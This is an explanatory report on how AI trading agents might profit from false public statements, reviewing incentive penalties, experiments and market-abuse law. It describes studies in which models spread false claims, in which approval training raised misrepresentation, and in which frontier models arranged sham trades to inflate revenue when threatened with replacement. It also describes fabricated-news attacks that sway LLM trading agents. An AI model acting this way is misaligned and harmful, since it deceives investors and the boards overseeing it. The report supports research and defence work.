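A turnover cost, which is an extra charge per share traded, first discourages the trades with the smallest expected gains, whether or not they involve a lie. In the table, a charge of $0.05 stops the third agent from trading on its true finding but leaves the liar with $80. A charge of $0.13 would make the false post worthless, but it would also stop every honest trade with an expected gain below $0.15. Even that charge wouldn't deter a bigger lie, such as the false takeover story that raised the price by about a dollar. A turnover cost might therefore lead an agent to tell fewer but more extreme lies.

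A designer may want a price-impact charge, which is higher for large trades because they move the price more. The charge in the table is $0.00005 multiplied by the square of the number of shares, or $50 for 1,000 shares. If it were ten times as high, the liar would do best to trade only 130 shares and would make about $8. As a trade gets smaller, a squared charge shrinks faster than the profit before the charge, so some small trade is still profitable unless the charge is high enough to push the best size below one share.

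*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* shows the same effect in a simulated market where the trader manipulates by orders alone. The trader pays a cost proportional to the sum of its squared trades. In the paper's formula for a simple pump and dump, raising this cost shrinks the best position but never to zero. The paper connects the danger to reward misspecification, a general machine learning problem in which the reward doesn't capture everything the designer wanted.

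Penalising the agent instead for the whole price change between its purchase and its sale would include the part that its post caused. It would also penalise the agent for every good investment, because an investor who buys a share profits only if the price rises.

The first two agents in the table place the same orders and sell at the same prices, so any penalty computed from their orders and trades must be the same for both. In practice, liars may sell sooner than honest researchers, and a penalty on quick sales could exploit that difference, but it would also catch ordinary short-term traders. A holding rule, which bans an agent from closing its position for a set time after it publishes, requires at least the time of publication, which order records don't contain.

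The price may also fall back later if the claim was false. That gives an investigator a clue, but honest research can be mistaken, and the price may fall for unrelated reasons.

### Adding a cost for false statements

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an AI whose reward covers only some of the features of the world that people care about. They identify conditions under which leaving out any feature can make people arbitrarily worse off, because the AI sacrifices it to improve the rewarded features. They give truthfulness as an example of something that the usual measures of success online fail to capture. A trading agent's reward that covers only profit and order behaviour also leaves out truthfulness, though in the 1,000-share example the loss is limited by how far readers believe the post.

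The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning has room for the missing cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping several separate costs within limits. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and Jᵢ(π) is its expected total for cost i, the problem is

maximise J(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

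Each cost function takes a situation, an action and the next situation, and returns a number. Since an action can include a statement, one cost function could score the agent's orders and another its statements. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same structure with long-run averages instead of discounted totals. The limits apply to expected values, so if each false post counts as 1, a limit of 1 allows an average of about one false post per run. A designer who wants no false posts has to set the limit to zero.

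One can also subtract the second cost from the reward, as with the penalty on orders. If each false post costs the agent $200, then in the 1,000-share example the reward for the post alone falls from $130 to −$70, and the reward for using both methods falls to −$120. An agent that publishes a true finding still earns $130. A position cap or trading charge could not separate false posts from true ones in this way.

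The result depends on how reliably the scoring function recognises false posts. If it catches only half of them, the expected penalty is $100 and the lie still earns $30. To make lying unprofitable, the function has to catch more than 65 percent of them or the designer has to raise the penalty. But a higher penalty can make honest posting unprofitable too if the function sometimes flags true posts. If it wrongly flags one true post in ten, a $200 penalty costs the honest researcher $20 on average, and a $2,000 penalty costs $200, more than the $130 profit.

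*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an AI whose goals include all the same features that people care about, and finds conditions under which those goals can still be catastrophically wrong. Penalizing a trading agent for false statements therefore closes one known gap without guaranteeing a good outcome, and it closes that gap only as well as the penalty's scoring function works.

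That function is much harder to build than a spoofing detector. Byrd had over 2.6 million runs of orders to train on, and he knew which ones came from a spoofer because he had programmed it. A function that scores statements needs examples of posts labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. It also needs information about the subject of each post. Scoring "A larger firm has agreed to pay $14 a share" requires knowing whether there is an agreement, and before the announcement perhaps only the two companies and their advisers know.

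## Experiments in which agents profited from what they said

A penalty for false statements is worth building only if agents would otherwise make money from them. The most direct test so far is Byrd's simulation, in which a trading agent controlled the tone of its posts. The agent's average profit rose by half when it could post, but the detailed figures are weaker evidence of manipulation than that average suggests.

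### An agent that chose its tone

About every 30 seconds, Byrd's agent receives its holdings, its open orders and a series of order-book snapshots, and outputs two numbers. The first, between −2 and 2, is the size of its order in thousands of shares, with negative values for sales. The agent can hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. The second number, between −1 and 1, sets the sentiment of its next post, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

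The agent learns with the TD3 algorithm, which suits actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network, the actor, chooses the two numbers. Two others, the critics, each estimate how much reward will follow, and training uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate the reward. The reward is the percentage change in the value of the agent's portfolio since its last action.

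A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, writes the post. Its prompt contains recent orders and the chosen sentiment in words, such as "extremely negative". The prompt also includes an instruction to write as an opinionated stock analyst and mention anything relevant the model knows about the company's products, management or competitors.

The post goes into a feed that a second trading program reads about once a minute. A classifier labels each post in a random sample as positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The program adds up the confidences for each label and trades on the label with the highest total. For example, two positive posts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 outweigh one negative post at 0.95. Llama had also written the rest of the feed, over 500,000 posts based on historical orders.

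Both programs trade on a simulated exchange that replays Nasdaq's complete order records for eight companies and one index fund on five days. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could not post and 180 in which it could. These are the average daily results across the nine symbols:

| Who is in the market | Trading agent | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | $518.11 | $10.91 |
| Both, agent doesn't post | $532.87 | −$17.30 |
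| Both, agent posts | $803.04 | −$19.75 |

Byrd gave the agent no goal except to maximise its reward, and no information about what its two numbers did. He concludes that it learned to use its posts to influence prices in its favour.

### Where the extra $270 came from

Posting raised the agent's profit by $270.17 and the reader's loss by $2.45, or 14 percent. The reader's added loss accounts for less than 1 percent of the agent's added profit. When the agent joined the market without posting, its orders turned the reader's small profit into a loss and cost the reader more than ten times as much as the posts did.

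The rest of the gain must have come from trades with the replayed orders. This is possible if a post leads the reader to buy, the reader's buying lifts the price, and the agent then sells to one of the historical buyers. In a real market, those buyers might notice the odd price movement and cancel their orders, but replayed orders can't respond to it.

Chance could also explain much of the difference. Byrd reports no significance test. A rough calculation from his averages and standard deviations, treating all 360 trials as independent, gives a standard error of about $197 for the $270 difference. A difference of at least that size, 1.4 standard errors, would occur by chance about one time in six. Profit rose for seven of the nine symbols, but nine coin tosses would give seven or more heads about one time in eleven. Both sets of trials used the same five days, so comparing them day by day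 might give a clearer answer.

The agent had also trained on the data used to measure its profit. In the tests without a reader, Byrd trained it on five passes through one hour of trading and evaluated it on the same hour. When he tested it on a later half-hour of the same day, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. For the trials with posting, he reports results only from periods the agent had trained on, so they don't show whether it had learned anything about posting that would work on another day.

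A useful check would be a third set of trials in which the agent posts but the reader doesn't see the posts. Byrd could also have compared the posts with the agent's positions, to see whether the agent sounded positive when it had shares to sell. His tables report only profits and losses. The experiment shows that such a system is easy to build, but only suggests that this agent manipulated the market.

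The agent chose the tone of a post and Llama supplied the facts, so the agent did not choose to lie in any ordinary sense, though some of the facts were wrong. One post accused other traders of a pump and dump and complained that somebody had sold 10,000 Apple shares within minutes, but no such sale had taken place near that time. Another announced a large short sale while predicting that the price would bounce, which would make the short sale lose money. Byrd noticed these examples in a casual reading and did not count how many posts contained errors.

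The part of the system trained for profit never saw the text, which a separate part wrote without being trained for profit. Together they can produce false posts that happen to suit the agent's trades. Checking each part separately could miss this, because a very positive tone isn't false and a language model's factual errors need not favour anyone's position.

Byrd's reader follows a fixed rule, so, unlike the readers in Benabou and Laroque's model, it never learns to distrust the feed. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with a learning agent, which might start to ignore the feed once manipulation passed some level.

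### Training a model to win approval

Byrd's agent could adjust only one number about each post. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the language model itself on what readers liked. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product listings, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles.

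For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, each with a different personality. (The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the version that most readers chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the readers' comments, so training minimises

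−log P(winning version) − Σ log P(comment i),

where the sum runs over the 20 readers. Neither method takes any account of whether the winning version was true.

The prompts did ask for the truth. The one for social media told the model to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", and the other two had similar wording. GPT-4o then checked the output for false or misleading content. With text feedback, the results were:

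| Model and task | Share flagged before training | Share flagged after | Relative change | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | 53.0% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | 50.5% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | 52.4% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | 54.9% |
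| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | 55.9% |

The relative changes sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 189 percent increase means that 48 posts in 1,000 contained invented figures after training, compared with 17 before. Llama's 14 percent increase in misrepresentation on the sales task amounts to three more misleading pitches in 1,000. Llama's social-media posts became more accurate and won more readers. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, but these numbers match different Llama runs. The run with the 6.3-point sales gain had only 5.7 percent more misrepresentation.

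For posts and campaign statements, GPT-4o checked only for numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, as one trained model did. It would also flag a false claim that a company will be bought for $14 a share, but not the same claim without the price.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18 percent on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. On social media, disinformation rose by 77 percent for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three combinations of model and training method. The sales finding is therefore more dependable, though the rates of misrepresentation are low.

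Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925 (56 percent) across 49 comparisons. El and Zou treat these choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, so the result is somewhat less certain than their statistics imply.

A trading agent that learns from its profits would face a similar pressure, because its posts earn money only if readers believe them and act on them. The pressure may be weaker in a market, because someone who buys a share after reading a false post may lose money and become more careful, whereas someone who only likes the post loses nothing. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which their simulated readers did not do.

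### Are false claims more persuasive?

El and Zou's results don't show whether falsehoods persuade readers or just accompany something else that does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has much better data on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

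Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction did, including instructions to use stories or moral appeals. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

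The researchers also estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent would be inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. The listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of about five.

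To test whether false claims made a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information. It did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they had accounted for the total number of claims. One kind of additional training made models almost 5 points more accurate without a detectable change in persuasiveness. Persuasive models seem to make many claims and get more of them wrong, but the false claims don't seem to be what makes them persuasive.

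In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching.

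Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. With so few groups, the gap between those figures doesn't mean much. More tellingly, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Some of this applies to markets. In a further experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than the canvassers did, so it can influence how people spend real money, at least in small amounts. Its effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that would matter little to an agent planning to sell within the hour. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was also 41 percent more persuasive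 than a 200-word message it had written. An agent that answers investors' questions may therefore be more persuasive, per reader, than one that only posts.

The finding that false claims are a by-product applies less well to markets. A political opinion rests on many considerations, so one more false claim adds little, whereas a single sentence about a takeover can make a share price jump because of what it claims.

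### Frontier models running businesses

The experiments by Byrd and by El and Zou used small models that are now dated. The closest evidence on frontier models, the most capable recent ones, comes from simulated businesses that trade goods instead of shares.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models, typically four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and can write to one another. The study covered 13 models. Their instructions were to run their businesses profitably and included nothing about deception or collusion.

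Li and colleagues classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False factual claims made up about 65 percent of these, or roughly one in twelve of all emails. The researchers checked claims about payments, stock and prices against the simulation's records, so the figure for false claims depends less on a language model's judgement than the others do.

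The study found little evidence that the models meant to deceive. Summaries of the model's reasoning were available for 131 emails with false claims, and the main AI judge did not confirm intent to mislead in any of them. Judges from two other companies' model families found four and five cases. The summaries may leave things out. However, in 69 emails that had passed as harmless, the reasoning showed that the model knew it was misrepresenting something.

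Many of the false claims look careless. The models made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. For 73 percent of them, the model had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. When an email contained claims that the models could check with their tools, they checked at least one before sending it only about a fifth of the time.

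It is also unclear whether the false claims were profitable. Models that earned more when running a business alone did not have higher rates of misaligned email. The rates ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, but some models sent too few emails for a reliable ranking. The emails a model received mattered more. After a rival sent it a misaligned email, the odds that its next email to that rival would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high.

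A second simulation provides a clearer case of models inflating figures on purpose. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had language models run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, which could exchange messages and trade freely. When the models were told only to maximise their net income, the researchers saw no misconduct. The researchers then told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days.

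GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, responded on the first day by proposing that the two rivals sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each firm would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of Astra each agreed to such a scheme in all three of their runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. The trades resemble the back-and-forth trading that Jiang and colleagues looked for in Shenzhen. The messages arranging them were quite frank, but the revenue figure would have misled the board members who read it.

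The researchers also tried a net-income target, with a rule that revalued leftover stock at market prices. Swaps at inflated prices became rare, because most of the gain disappeared when the firms closed their books. Two copies of Astra then found another method. Near the end, they stopped selling speciality coffee to the retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. The order-book penalty had a similar effect in the 1,000-share example.

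Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices. El and Zou instructed their models to be faithful, but this worked less well, perhaps because they were also training the models to win approval. Astra received no further training. The comparison is loose because the models and the misconduct also differed.

Sugiura and colleagues mention reports from Anthropic and from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, that models colluded on prices or misled suppliers in business simulations. So there is reasonable evidence that frontier models will sometimes say false things or arrange sham trades while pursuing a business goal, but less evidence that the false statements themselves are profitable.

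### The missing experiment

None of these studies let a frontier model both trade securities and make public statements in a market that reacts to them. Byrd's agent could do both, but its language model was small and most of the market activity was replayed from a recording. El and Zou's models and the political persuaders placed no orders. The vending and coffee firms could trade goods and send messages, but they had no public share price that a rumour could move.

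A better experiment would need other traders who can change their orders after reading a post and can learn to ignore an unreliable source. The simulated company should have a known true value and a record of events, so that researchers can check every claim. They could compare an agent that can't post, one whose posts nobody sees and one with an audience, each with and without an order-book penalty. If false posts were more common with the penalty, that would be direct evidence that it makes agents switch from spoofing to lying.

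Cost is probably not the main obstacle. A 90-day run of *CoffeeBench*, with six agents taking hundreds or thousands of actions each, cost an average of $124 in model fees.

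## When the readers are trading agents too

The profit from a false post depends on what its readers do. In the 1,000-share example, they buy enough to raise the price by $0.15. Human readers tend to disagree. Some believe a takeover story and buy, others doubt it and sell to them, and many don't see it until the evening. Language models that follow the same news feeds may disagree less and react within seconds, in which case the same post would earn its author more.

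### How often a false story changes a trade

Wang and Saxena measured how easily fabricated information sways their small GPT-4o-mini trading agent. They recorded its decision for each of 15 US stocks, then added one fabricated item to the text it reads and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares. They assumed the attacker can post publicly but has no access to the agent and doesn't know which model it runs on.

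The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions. Fabricated information changed the decision in 62 percent of runs, while instruction-style attacks, which try to give the model new orders, did so in only 14 percent. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's job of trading on the news, which can lead it to act on false information even when it ignores a stranger's orders. When they repeated 150 decisions with nothing added, none changed, so random variation doesn't account for the result. They acknowledge that this check can't rule out the possibility that adding any text at all affects decisions.

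A faked event can change an agent's decision without producing the trade the manipulator wants. In a separate test of 990 runs with different kinds of faked event, the agent changed its decision in 543 runs and made exactly the intended trade in 474 of them, or 48 percent of all runs. In most of the other 69, bad news led it to cancel a planned purchase without selling anything.

Other studies report smaller effects. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, replaced a tenth of the news articles that a team of GPT-4.1 agents read about Bitcoin and four large technology stocks with false ones. The false articles changed 22 percent of the decisions they could have turned into a sale and 19 percent of those they could have turned into a purchase, counting only changes to the decision the attacker wanted. This stricter count explains some of the gap with Wang and Saxena's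 result. The genuine articles probably also weakened the attack, since most of them presumably concerned the same asset and could contradict the false ones. In Wang and Saxena's study, a false claim changed every decision even when it appeared among up to 240 other headlines, but those were general market news that didn't contradict it.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real Bitcoin news, such as altering a figure or a cause. Their attacker could also alter the trading agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Over 60 trading days in 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's decisions (27 percent), or 14 when the attacker could not alter the instructions.

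The share of decisions that misinformation changes is also a poor predictor of the reader's losses. The Bitcoin agent earned 23.5 percent over the period without misinformation and 22.3 percent with it. It earned more than 39 percent under three rival methods of writing misinformation, because Bitcoin happened to move in favour of the altered trades. Na and colleagues likewise found that the share of changed decisions did not correspond to the amount of money lost. A manipulator only needs readers to buy while he is selling, whether or not they lose money over two months.

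### What the agents respond to

Wang and Saxena's agent relied heavily on surface signs of credibility. One false claim changed the agent's decision in every trial, but the same claim never did once they removed either its named source or its urgent wording. They tried each wording only five times on a single stock, so the exact rates may not replicate. Genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so a filter that blocked these features would stop the agent from reacting to real events.

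Lu and Zhang (2026) seem to contradict this in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They had small language models search 17.4 million news articles and estimate probabilities for 500 questions whose answers were already known. One fabricated article moved 56 percent of the forecasts it targeted across the 50 percent line. Some of those would have moved anyway, since rerunning the model shifted 12 percent and adding five balanced articles pushed 30 percent upward across the line. Attributing fabricated articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference.

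The two findings may be compatible. Wang and Saxena removed a source from the wording of the claim, while Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name attached to the article. A model could easily give weight to "investigators said" in a sentence and overlook the name of the website. The model did not find out in either study whether the source had made the claim.

The effect of false information also depends on what the agent already planned to do. A set of fabricated technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy and the real indicators already favoured buying. For a pump and dump, the useful readers are those that would otherwise have stayed out of the market, because an agent that was going to buy anyway adds nothing to the post's effect.

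### When many agents make the same mistake

If each agent made its own mistakes, some would buy too much and others too little, and in a large group most of this would cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* why shared mistakes don't. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two agents. With N agents, the variance of their average error is

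(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. To estimate the second, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and value. About half of the variance left in a single model's orders would remain however many models were averaged.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general benchmarks. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies, so using several providers may not help much.

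Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside programs that placed random orders. When the models saw a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market rose. The researchers then showed every model eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, prices followed the true value less closely as the models' share rose. In a market with only language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

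These comments were a much stronger intervention than one false post. They were constant and unanimous, and they included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the effect may come from the models following that instruction. Each simulated market also used a single model family and had no traders who knew the comments were false and could profit by trading against them.

### The $0.15 revisited

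In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the price changes in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The same rule shows how the 1,000-share example depends on its readers. Suppose every reader who trades buys or sells the same number of shares, and the price would rise by $0.50 if all readers bought. A rise of $0.15 then means that the percentage of readers who buy is 30 points higher than the percentage who sell, for example 40 percent and 10 percent.

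Now suppose that 60 percent of unprotected trading agents buy and none sell, while only 10 percent of agents with a good defence buy. These round numbers are close to Wang and Saxena's average and to the result for their best defence, though their figures count every kind of changed decision. The post's author still trades 1,000 shares and pays $0.02 a share in costs.

| Who reads the post | Buyers minus sellers | Rise in price | Author's profit |
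|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | $0.15 | $130 |
| Half people, half unprotected agents | 45% | $0.225 | $205 |
| Unprotected agents | 60% | $0.30 | $280 |
| Half unprotected, half protected agents | 35% | $0.175 | $155 |
| Protected agents | 10% | $0.05 | $30 |

A designer who sets a penalty for false statements therefore has to know who reads them. The $200 penalty deters the post when people read it, but when the readers are unprotected agents, the author still comes out $80 ahead, even if the designer catches every lie. In the fourth row, the lie earns more than it would from people, even though half the agents have a good defence.

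The 60 percent could arise in two ways. If the agents decide independently, about 60 percent of them buy each time and the price reliably rises by $0.30. If they all run the same model on the same text, they may all buy 60 percent of the time and otherwise do nothing, so the author makes $480 when they buy and loses $20 when they don't. The average profit is $280 either way, so correlation makes the profit less predictable but doesn't raise the average. The higher average comes from having fewer readers who sell to the ones who believe the story. But correlation makes very large price moves more likely, and those do the most harm to everyone else in the market.

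Wang and Saxena's data look more like the second case. In their test of faked events, nearly half of the event-stock pairs changed the agent's decision in every run, so many copies of that agent would often change their decisions together.

None of these studies measured a live market. Those that tested agents on real assets, including Wang and Saxena's and Liu and colleagues', replayed historical prices, which can't respond to an agent's orders. In Ross and colleagues' study, prices do respond, but only by a rule the researchers chose. In a real market, better-informed traders might sell into the rise and shrink it.

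The number of agents reading a given feed is also unknown. Wang and Saxena estimate that a successful false story leads an agent with a $20,000 budget to place about $16,000 of orders. A thousand such agents would place $16 million of orders, which would hardly matter for Apple but could be many times the value of all the shares on offer in a small company.

### Defences on the reader's side

Larger models were somewhat harder to fool in Wang and Saxena's tests. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini. It recognised fake indicators that contradicted the real ones, but specific false claims about events still worked 93 percent of the time. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45 percent of cases overall, but it resisted false claims about events better than GPT-4o did, particularly when it had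 no plan to buy. These tests covered only five stocks, and the strongest models of autumn 2026 might do better. Still, a model can check a claim only against data that bear on it, and a price chart doesn't show whether a merger is real.

Some models also look safer in tests than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every fabricated item that the researchers marked as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46 percent of runs when the same material appeared as an ordinary headline.

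Dividing the work among several agents helped if the design was right. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts who debate before a trader decides | 74% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three separate analysts, then a summariser, then trader | 9% |

The false story appeared in the intermediate reports every time. In the most successful arrangement, the summariser weighed it against the other analysts' findings and wrote a cautious report, which the trader usually declined to act on. In the debate, the analysts persuaded one another to agree, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

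In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found that the arrangement of agents matters. They fed negative posts about Apple to several designs in a replay of November 2021. A single agent's return for the month fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. The return fell by at most about 1 point in a design where three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources (company accounts, news and social media) and a fourth combined their views. The designs ranked similarly with a second language model. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, even when they made up most of what the agent read on social media. The evidence is thin because it covers one stock in one month, and Sua and colleagues note that negative posts could sometimes give the correct signal in a falling market.

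An agent can also limit how much any story changes its portfolio. *TradeTrap* (2025) found that fake news caused large swings in the holdings of a flexible agent but not of one that followed a fixed procedure and kept its investments spread out. The second agent still treated the false stories as true, but its procedure limited how much it could trade on them. Smaller trades may be enough to limit the effect on the market. In the table above, if unprotected agents each bought half as many shares, the rise would fall from $0.30 to $0.15. Wang and Saxena recommend a similar limit on trades that depend on one unverified claim, but didn't measure its effect.

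Checking sources is difficult. Limiting Lu and Zhang's forecasters to the 2,000 most common publishers protected them from fabricated articles by unknown publishers, but not from those carrying an approved publisher's name. Keeping only the most relevant articles backfired, because articles written to mislead on a particular question score as highly relevant to it. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median worked well against one false article, but with five, the attacker often controlled the median. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring confirmation from independent sources, which none of these studies tested.

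Comparing news with market history may also help. When Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and similar past periods, misinformation changed 11 of 60 decisions instead of 16, a difference that could be due to chance. In a real pump and dump, recent prices would also reflect buying by the manipulator and the first readers, which might seem to confirm the story.

Readers could learn from experience to discount an unreliable feed, as they do in Benabou and Laroque's model. But a language model doesn't learn from a bad trade unless someone retrains it or it keeps notes. Liu and colleagues' agent kept a memory of past news and decisions, and daily misinformation still changed about a quarter of its decisions.

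Checking stories also means giving up the profit from trading early on true ones. Suppose an agent that buys immediately gains 10 cents a share if a story is true and loses 10 cents if it is false, while one that waits for confirmation gains and loses nothing. Buying immediately is profitable on average if more than half of the stories are true. If defences become common and drive most liars away, the remaining stories are more often true, and an agent that skips the check earns more than its careful competitors.

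## How market-abuse law treats orders and statements

Readers who don't check statements themselves usually rely on a securities regulator to deter false ones. Market-abuse law has long banned both manipulative orders and false statements, mostly in separate provisions, whereas an order-book penalty covers only orders. Many of these provisions are hard to apply to trading agents because they depend on what a person knew or intended.

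### Separate bans

Congress addressed manipulation through trades and through statements separately in section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9(a)(2) bans carrying out a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Section 9(a)(4) bans anyone buying or selling a security from making a false or misleading statement about it to induce trading, if the statement concerns a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) and the person knew or had reasonable ground to believe that it was false. Since 2010 both bans have also covered securities that don't trade on an exchange, which include many penny stocks.

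In practice, the SEC and private investors rely more on SEC Rule 10b-5. Part (b) of the rule bans untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Separate rules apply to opinions. Parts (a) and (c) ban fraudulent schemes and acts, so they can also cover orders.

Futures and many other derivatives fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. In 2010 Congress added a ban on spoofing. The act also bans false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, covers both deceptive schemes and untrue statements.

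The European Union (2024) makes a similar division in Article 12 of its Market Abuse Regulation. Point (a) covers orders, trades and "any other behaviour" likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. Point (b) covers deceptive conduct that is likely to affect a price. Point (c) covers spreading information, including rumours, if the person who spread it "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading. The United Kingdom kept the same wording after leaving the EU.

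| Provision | Conduct | Mental state | What else a case requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | Series of trades | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Active trading or a price change |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(4) | Statement by a buyer or seller | Purpose of inducing trades; knew or had reasonable ground to believe it was false | Material falsehood |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Statement | Scienter | Material falsehood connected to a purchase or sale |
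| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Bid or offer | Intent to cancel before execution | Nothing beyond the order |
| Commodity Exchange Act, false reports | Report on market conditions | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Falsehood that tends to affect a price |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Scheme or statement | Intent or recklessness | Deception connected to a commodity, future or swap |
| EU Article 12(1)(a) | Order, trade or other behaviour | None stated | Likely false signal or artificial price |
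| EU Article 12(1)(b) | Order, trade or other behaviour | None stated | Deception and a likely effect on the price |
| EU Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading information | Knew or ought to have known it was false | Likely false signal or artificial price |

Private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 also have to show that they relied on the false statement and lost money because of it.

The European text does not require any particular mental state for orders, so a firm could apparently break point (a) without meaning to. The firm has a defence if it acted for legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The US bans on manipulative trades and spoofing both require purpose or intent.

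The European duty to watch for abuse is weighted more towards orders than the bans are. Article 16 requires trading venues, and firms that arrange or execute trades professionally, to report suspicious orders and transactions, including cancellations. It doesn't require them to look for suspicious posts. A broker might report a customer who sold shares straight after a rumour, but only if the broker happened to see the rumour.

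### What the speaker has to have known

Scienter is the hardest of these requirements to apply to software. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that carelessness is not enough. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), it applied the same requirement to the SEC. Lower courts generally accept recklessness too, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is enough. Recklessness here is much more serious than carelessness, and typically means that the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

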